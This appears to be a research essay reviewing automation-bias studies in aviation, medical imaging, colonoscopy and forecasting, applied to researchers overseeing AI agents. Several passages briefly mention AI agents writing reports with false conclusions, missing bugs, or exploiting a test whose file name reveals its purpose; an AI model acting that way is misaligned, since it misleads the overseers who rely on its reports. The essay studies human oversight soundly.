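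The second student had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker. With only 48 pairs and 48 individuals, it could also have missed a modest benefit. Because the participants were students, it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a second expert. In a companion study run by NASA's Ames Research Center, pairs of professional pilots also made these errors. But no pilots worked alone in that study, so it could not show whether a second pilot reduced errors.

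### Wrong advice and missing advice

In Skitka's first experiment, students followed 65% of the automated aid's wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it did not announce. This suggests that wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice, but both kinds of failure occurred repeatedly in the same session, so students may have come to expect one more than the other.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, designed a cleaner comparison, though the task was diagnosing faults in a simulated process-control system, not flying. Participants with a decision aid first completed several trials in which it worked perfectly. Then, without warning, one group lost the aid and another received wrong advice from it. A control group never had an aid.

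The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload while it was correct, but speed, accuracy and workload all got worse when it failed. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid had disappeared took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as a sign of complacency.

A likely reason is that someone without advice knows she has to work out the answer herself, while someone with wrong advice already has an answer. Similarly, a researcher can easily see that an AI agent has crashed halfway through an experiment, but a finished report with a false conclusion gives her no obvious reason to check it. Missing advice can also go unnoticed, however. Skitka's students often did not realise that an event had occurred, and a researcher may not realise that an AI reviewer has overlooked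 a bug, because the review looks the same as it would if there were no bug.

### How far the comparison with research holds

Researchers who use AI agents also see long runs of good output, but their agents are less consistently reliable than a cockpit instrument. An agent may be excellent at plotting data and poor at designing controls. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to hope that such variation keeps people alert. However, its participants could see a malfunction on the display if they looked. If a researcher cannot see an agent's mistakes, an unreliable agent may look as consistent as a reliable one.

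A researcher who supervises several agents while writing a paper is in a similar position to the participants who had to steer, manage fuel and monitor at once. Participants detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task, but setting aside time just for reviewing may not be enough. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, including interpreting heart traces and detecting cancer in scans. People giving a task their full attention may notice a gauge in a red zone but still miss a subtle error of judgment.

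The two-person result may be too optimistic for research, because the second student could see the accurate gauges. A co-author who reads only the AI-written summary has no independent information, so she could pay full attention and still miss the same error as her colleague.

Researchers have much more time than the participants in Skitka's experiments, where a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A researcher can spend days on an analysis, rerun it or ask someone to reproduce it. That should make errors easier to catch, if she uses the time for checking and not for starting more experiments.

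By contrast, researchers often have no equivalent of a gauge that is always right. If an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest, there may be no reference value to check the result against. The code, the measurements and the summary may all come from the same agent. The researcher may have to design a new experiment to test the claim.

This also makes automation bias harder to identify. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the concept requires accessible evidence against the system's output. On their view, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be biased if the instruments show a visible discrepancy, but not if there is no contrary evidence. A researcher who overlooks a revealing file name in a log has missed accessible evidence, but one who accepts a false result that only a month-long replication could expose may have made a reasonable decision that turned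 out badly. Many research errors fall between these cases because the evidence does not yet exist but someone could produce it in an afternoon.

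## Diagnostic experiments with doctors of different experience

Researchers can compare novices and experts more directly on medical images than in cockpits. They can show a trainee and a specialist with 15 years of practice the same scan and the same wrong advice, then check both answers against a known diagnosis.

### Wrong advice at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting categories, but the experimenters had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

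| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The moderately experienced group did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced group. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, so most of the protection seems to have come late in a career. Dratsch said in the article that the effect on highly experienced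 radiologists was a surprise.

When the suggestions were right, the most and least experienced groups differed by only 2.6 points, compared with 25.7 points when the suggestions were wrong. If a system with the same effects were wrong in 5% of cases, the very experienced group would score about 80.5% overall and the inexperienced group about 76.7%. The experienced readers would catch far more of the system's errors, but a manager who compared those averages might conclude that experience hardly mattered.

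Each loss in the table combines the benefit of right advice with the damage from wrong advice, and the two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have scored 50% alone and very experienced ones 70%, and both sets of mammograms were equally hard, wrong advice would have lowered the inexperienced group's score by 30.2 points and the very experienced group's by 24.5. The difference between the groups would be about 6 points, much less than the 23-point difference between their losses in the table.

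In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. This could bias the result in either direction, because frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

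### Comparing doctors with their own unaided work

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* includes a baseline without AI, which the mammography experiment lacked. In this 2025 study, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

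With so few readers, this result cannot show that experts are immune to automation bias. But the type of error may help explain why they did so well, since experience may protect people best against mistakes they have met before. One of the false alarms was an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. A specialist has probably seen many of these and knows that they can look like aneurysms.

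*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study of mammography, found no such advantage. Average error did not differ significantly with experience of reading mammograms or using AI tools. However, the averages were close to zero and individual errors varied widely, so overdiagnoses and underdiagnoses may have cancelled out, which would have hidden any difference in the size of the errors.

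AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that readers were also less likely to look at the cancers the AI had missed, and looked at them for less time.

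This suggests that some of the omission errors occurred because readers never looked at the tumour, so their skill at recognising one could not help. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the 32-point drop does not show how many extra cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

### When the strongest readers lose the most

An older reanalysis suggests that skilled readers can lose more accuracy with computer aid than weaker ones. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used data from 50 professionals, 30 of them radiologists. Each had read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with a computer tool that marked suspicious areas and once without it. The original investigators had found no significant average effect of the tool.

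Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average concealed opposite effects. They measured each reader's skill from the unaided readings:

**Skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy patients recalled**

A perfect reader would score 1, and someone who recalled patients (called them back for more tests) at random would score 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without the tool.

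| Share of cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, unaided | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 most skilled readers, unaided | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Tool alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With the tool, the less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. This left those six at about 26%, below the 29.3% that the other readers detected without the tool.

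A likely reason is that the tool correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers. Skilled readers who would otherwise have suspected a faint shadow may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Two follow-up studies by the same group support this. They used many cancers that the tool had failed to mark correctly, and radiologists detected significantly fewer cancers with the tool than without it. But missing marks cannot be the whole explanation, because in the statistical model the most skilled readers also lost sensitivity on some cancers that the tool had marked correctly.

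The finding about the best readers is fragile. It is based on six people and 15 cancers, and the loss amounts to about 13 missed detections. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing the pattern in the data. Chance could also have contributed. The six readers were classed as the best partly because of how they did in the unaided session, and people who do unusually well once tend to do slightly worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because skill scores did not correlate significantly with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the two were unrelated.

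### How both results can hold

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists who had all seen the same wrong suggestions, while Povyakalo and colleagues compared readers' aided work with their own unaided work. An expert can do better than a novice on the first comparison and worse on the second. For example, if wrong advice lowers an expert's accuracy from 80% to 50% and a novice's from 40% to 25%, the expert is still twice as accurate but has lost 30 percentage points, compared with the novice's 15.

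Experts have more to lose on difficult cases because they would have solved more of them alone. They also have less to gain on easy cases, since the six best readers already detected 92.2% of the easier cancers unaided and even a perfect tool could have added less than eight percentage points.

The studies also defined expertise differently. Dratsch and colleagues grouped radiologists by experience, while Povyakalo and colleagues grouped readers by their scores in the study, and long experience does not guarantee a high score.

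The form of the advice may also matter. Radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw a definite category and could check whether it fitted the image. When the older tool marked nothing, readers had no claim to check and had to keep searching on their own. Experience may help more with judging a claim than with continuing to search, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Pathologists under time pressure

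Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, with and without AI, and also examined time pressure and experience. For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells required for one type of DNA sequencing. The AI was a working system, and about half of its estimates were highly accurate.

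The AI brought the estimates closer to the true percentage overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. But when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. So a tool can make estimates more accurate on average and still make some important yes-or-no decisions worse.

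These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With only 19 cases in each condition, a few extreme estimates could account for much of that difference. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually feel rushed because of their caseload rather than a countdown.

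The experiment also showed an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier judgment had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. With a time limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 29%, crossing the 25% line without fully accepting the AI's figure.

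Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Poor AI estimates influenced the experts less than better ones did, but still influenced them, so the experts could only partly tell good advice from bad.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands. Someone with more than 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five years and the same confidence. Participants who were more confident working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more.

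This measure does not distinguish rejecting a good estimate from rejecting a bad one, so lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgment. It also counts any change between the two sessions as a response to the AI, so the more experienced pathologists may simply have been more consistent. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

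### Physicians trained to use AI

Knowing about AI's weaknesses might protect doctors in a way that years of practice do not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

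The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

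| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six cases and the errors did not affect the other three, the adjusted loss in reasoning score was about 28 points for each case with flawed advice. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

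The physicians did not have to use the system, so they could have avoided the errors by relying on their own knowledge. This choice makes the trial a closer match to research work than experiments in which advice appears automatically, because an engineer usually chooses whether to ask an AI agent for help. Someone who has asked for an answer may also be more inclined to accept it.

In the trial, 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians enough to offset the errors. The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice in the comparison group, as in the mammography experiment.

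Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general difficulty in rejecting advice from a source that seems competent.

Doctors may also copy AI output less often in practice than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial with real patients in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. But the trial included no planted errors, and similar notes do not show whether a doctor would have noticed one.

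### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Even doctors who handle AI advice well might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can draw a box on the screen around a possible polyp. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, such a system raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

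Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the centres adopted AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

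The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports that patients' age and sex also predicted detection in that analysis. It quotes the researchers' conclusion that the result suggests "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

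Even if AI causes a loss of this size, clinics could still be better off using it. Taken at face value, the 14.4-point gain in the randomised trial and the 6-point loss in Poland imply that a clinic would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 29% of its colonoscopies. The loss would matter most when the system was unavailable or failed to mark a growth.

### Objections to the Polish result

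Sánchez argues that the study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. The researchers compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the autumn and the winter. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured.

Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that once the centres had introduced AI, they randomly allocated colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This reduces the concern that doctors might have saved AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, which would have left fewer adenomas in the unaided group. Random allocation makes the aided and unaided patients in the second period comparable with each other, but not with patients from the first period.

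The decline could also have occurred without any loss of skill. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each polyp might search less actively without it, yet still be able to search as well as before if she tried. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI might be part of the cause. Lost skill could take much longer to rebuild than a changed habit, which might reverse within weeks of switching the system off.

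### The Norwegian follow-up

A prospective trial in Norway tested what happens after doctors stop using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

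| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After its removal, neither group's results differed significantly from those before AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies before AI but only 56 of its 476 afterwards, which raised the later average. Among the six experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

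The Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss of skill less likely. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but its own confidence interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps the Norwegian one, and a modest decline is compatible with both. The studies also used different measures, because the Norwegian doctors recorded polyps by size without confirming which were adenomas.

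Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors performed their unaided colonoscopies while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A habit of waiting for the AI to draw its box might affect the first group but fade in the second.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the system or rarely used it. Doctors who never depended on AI would be little affected by its removal, so the trial is a weaker test of what happens to experts who do depend on it. The trial also included no doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a decline, particularly among the less experienced.

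Other studies of colonoscopy are somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster after AI arrived, while those with low rates did not. As with the Norwegian trial, three years of practice could account for some of the improvement. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six endoscopists retrospectively in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI performed better afterwards. Beginners may learn where to look from a tool that points to polyps, but a study of six people is only weak evidence of this.

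### What this implies for researchers

Judging by the medical evidence, senior researchers will probably reject a flawed AI analysis more often than newcomers, but still accept some errors they would have avoided alone. The experts' advantage was large in the mammography experiment and complete in the small aneurysm study. But no study here suggests that an organisation could rely on experienced reviewers to catch most of a system's mistakes, and the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half.

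Experts' advantage may be smaller in AI research. A radiologist has the whole mammogram in front of her and has seen thousands like it. A researcher reading an AI agent's report may see only the results the agent included. She may also face errors that are new to everyone, such as a test whose file name reveals its purpose to the model. If experts resist best when they recognise a familiar type of mistake, as the aneurysm study hints, long experience with human errors may prepare them poorly for the errors of AI agents.

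The effort needed to check AI output could widen this gap. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a doctor can quickly inspect the area it marks. Checking a written diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but if it is correct, checking an AI-written conclusion about whether a model is safe would be more like checking a written diagnosis than inspecting a marked area.

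Job titles don't reliably predict who will resist deferring to AI. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones in every phase, although they may have overestimated the size of some polyps. An AI developer would learn more about which of its staff can catch an agent's errors by planting a few known errors in their work than by counting their years in the field.

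Work at an AI developer resembles the Polish situation more than the Norwegian one. The developer's researchers use AI continually, and they usually work unaided only between tasks they have given to an agent. If habits from aided work carry over, a researcher might check her own code for bugs less thoroughly because she is used to an AI reviewer pointing them out. She may also have fewer chances to practise than the Polish endoscopists, who still performed many procedures unaided. The colonoscopy results cannot establish how fast such skills fade in programming, and trials with programmers offer more direct evidence on that question.

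Resisting AI advice can also lead to errors when the advice is correct, which these experiments mostly leave out. The experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight, but nobody has shown that they rejected mainly its bad estimates. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in almost 18% of cases where the suggestion they saw was correct.

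## Experiments in which experts reject good advice

Psychologists who study forecasting have long worried about the opposite of automation bias. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl showed that statistical formulas could predict outcomes better than clinical experts, but the experts were sceptical. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a later meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. They write that experts and lay people still often choose the less accurate human forecast.

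### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

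Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes can lead to more errors. If an algorithm gets 10 forecasts in 100 wrong and a person gets 20 wrong, someone who switches from the algorithm to the person doubles her error rate. But a single mistake is sometimes a good reason to stop relying on a system. If an AI agent has read the wrong column of a data file, every result it calculated from that column is suspect.

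In these experiments, participants who had not seen the algorithm's performance chose it more often than they chose a person, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Other researchers often cite the experiments as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, but the aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm make mistakes. A researcher might therefore reject an agent whose code sometimes crashes but rely on one whose code always runs and sometimes measures the wrong thing, even if the second agent is wrong more often.

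### How much weight people give to advice

Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. They then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

**Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

A score of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice and so scored 0.45.

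That was the average score when the experimenters said the advice came from an algorithm. When they said the same number came from other people, the average was 0.30, which would have moved the guess only to 149. The person weighed 164 pounds, so taking more advice made people more accurate. Logg and colleagues call this preference for algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation". Researchers they asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

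Participants in another experiment chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when the alternative was their own, 66% did.

But people can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still use them too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. The best weight for one other person's guess is about 0.5, because averaging two equally good guesses cancels some of the error. For the algorithm it is close to 1, because the participant's own guess adds almost nothing to the other 314. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person (0.34 compared with 0.24), but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

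### National security professionals

To test whether expertise mattered, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts. Lay people again relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either.

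The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the lay people's were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues attribute the lay people's greater accuracy to the professionals' reluctance to use advice with that label. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

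| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

This is weak evidence that rejecting the advice was a mistake. Someone who copied it every time would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% to every question. The sanctions forecast may have been reasonable when the forecasters made it, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but three events are too few to tell. The evidence that people give too little weight to good advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made these professionals less accurate.

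It is also unclear whether expertise caused the difference. The professionals were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the lay people. The finding that the professionals took less advice combines results from all four tasks, including the photograph and the Tesla forecast, where Logg and colleagues expected neither group to feel expert. Confidence or professional habit could therefore explain the difference as well as knowledge could. But Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced attorneys took less advice than law students when estimating verdicts.

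Someone who gives almost no weight to any advice is well protected against automation bias, but she has not shown that she can tell good advice from bad. A forecaster would usually have done worse by ignoring the Tesla advice, but often better by ignoring the sanctions advice.

### Doctors who underuse AI

In a radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, doctors gave AI predictions less weight than the predictions' accuracy warranted. This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones.

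Doctors who give good and bad predictions similar weight can show both underreliance and automation bias. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a disease, and the AI estimates 70%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, she ends at 46%. She has moved too little if 70% was the better estimate, and 16 points in the wrong direction if her own 30% was better. She would show underreliance in an experiment with mostly good predictions and automation bias in one with many planted errors.

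Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found that a language model working alone scored higher on diagnostic cases than doctors who had access to it. The doctors could have matched the model by copying its answers, so access alone did not give them the full benefit. This result is weak evidence about current practice, because both the models and doctors' familiarity with them have changed.

By 2025, some doctors were using AI output. In a trial by Qazi and others with physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI, planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered diagnostic scores, which would not have happened if the physicians had ignored the recommendations.

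Many more doctors now consult AI by choice. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a JAMA study of 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who used an AI information platform. They sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions were outside the clinician's own field. Those questions fit the theory that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves, but in some specialties most questions concerned the clinician's own field. The study did not examine whether doctors accepted the answers or whether the answers were right. Three of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform.

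Doctors can also miss out on good advice without rejecting it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an emergency department trial in which exhausted doctors stopped opening an accurate AI tool. Tiredness may reduce the use of a tool that takes effort to open, but it could lead doctors to accept output unread if the output appears automatically and takes effort to check.

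### Systems that outperform doctors

Doctors have more reason to accept AI advice when the AI is much better than they are. In a 2026 study published in *Science*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the written records of 76 emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

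The Substack writer allenlimd explains in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that these figures are for triage, when little information is available, and that a second physician scored 50%. The model was therefore right in 51 cases and the two physicians in 42 and 38. In the study's other experiments, allenlimd argues, the scoring favoured the AI by rewarding long lists of possibilities. According to *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, Brodeur and colleagues themselves stress that they used only text, whereas doctors can also use images, sounds and non-verbal cues.

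Models may also be better at some parts of diagnosis than others. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate at making final diagnoses but worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor might then have good reason to defer to a model's final diagnosis but not to assume that it has listed every alternative.

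Microsoft's study, published in Science in October 2026, found a much larger gap. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides which questions to ask and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as results arrive.

Park (2026) reports in a Korean news article that the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% of the time with textbooks and web search. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park also reports the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, so the figures may exaggerate the system's advantage over the doctors who would see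 these patients.

Both studies in Science compared AI with doctors who worked without it. They show how much doctors could gain from good advice, but not how much of it doctors would accept or whether they would notice the AI's mistakes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Experts doing their own work

Experts may also be better at resisting wrong advice in their own work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of systems that help people analyse data, many of which explain their recommendations. They noticed that the evidence for automation bias was weaker or absent when people with relevant expertise did realistic tasks.

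The review's counts are inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche write that nine studies found automation bias and four did not, but their list of nine includes one study twice, so it contains only eight. Their breakdown by participant and task covers ten studies, those eight and two more. They also cite one study as finding little or no bias and later count it among those that found bias. They give the number of studies reviewed as 37 in one place and 41 in another. The table follows the breakdown by participant and task.

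| Participants and task | Studies that found bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online crowd workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant expertise on a task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| People with relevant expertise on a realistic task | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The pattern still holds after these corrections, but it depends on only seven studies in the bottom row. The middle row suggests that expertise alone may not be enough. In those two studies, participants such as medical students labelled medical articles by topic, which was not part of their usual work. Ziadeh and Knoche think the main cause may be motivation, since crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to check a recommendation carefully. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict uncertain outcomes, which is harder than judging something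 they can verify.

Experts who ignored a system completely would also show no automation bias. The mammography results show that experts can have this bias even when the task is familiar.

This pattern is encouraging because researchers at AI developers are experts doing real work. But they may care much more about some of that work than the rest. A researcher whose own paper depends on an AI analysis has a strong reason to check it, but she may have little more motivation than a crowd worker when she has to approve the twentieth agent-written report of the week on somebody else's project.

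### When deferring is rational

Microsoft's figures strongly support deferring to the system, which was wrong on about 52 of the 304 difficult cases. If its errors were unrelated to those of physicians with reference materials, a typical physician would have been right in about 19 of those 52 cases, but wrong in about 161 of the cases the system got right. A physician who always kept her own answer would therefore lose more than eight correct diagnoses for each one she gained, compared with always accepting the system's.

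But this argument assumes that someone has to choose between the two answers. A person checking an AI can also call for more evidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease. Alone, the doctor judges 800 correctly and the AI judges 900 correctly. Their errors are unrelated, and a further test always gives the right answer.

| | Doctor uses her own answer | Doctor adopts the AI's answer | Further test settles disagreements |
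|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 800 | 900 | 980 |
| AI errors avoided, out of 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Further tests needed | 0 | 0 | 260 |

The doctor halves the number of wrong diagnoses by adopting the AI's answer every time, but she no longer detects any of the AI's errors. If no further test is available, patients are better off when she defers, because a correct diagnosis helps them no matter who makes it. Average accuracy is a good measure here as long as the AI's mistakes are no more harmful than the doctor's.

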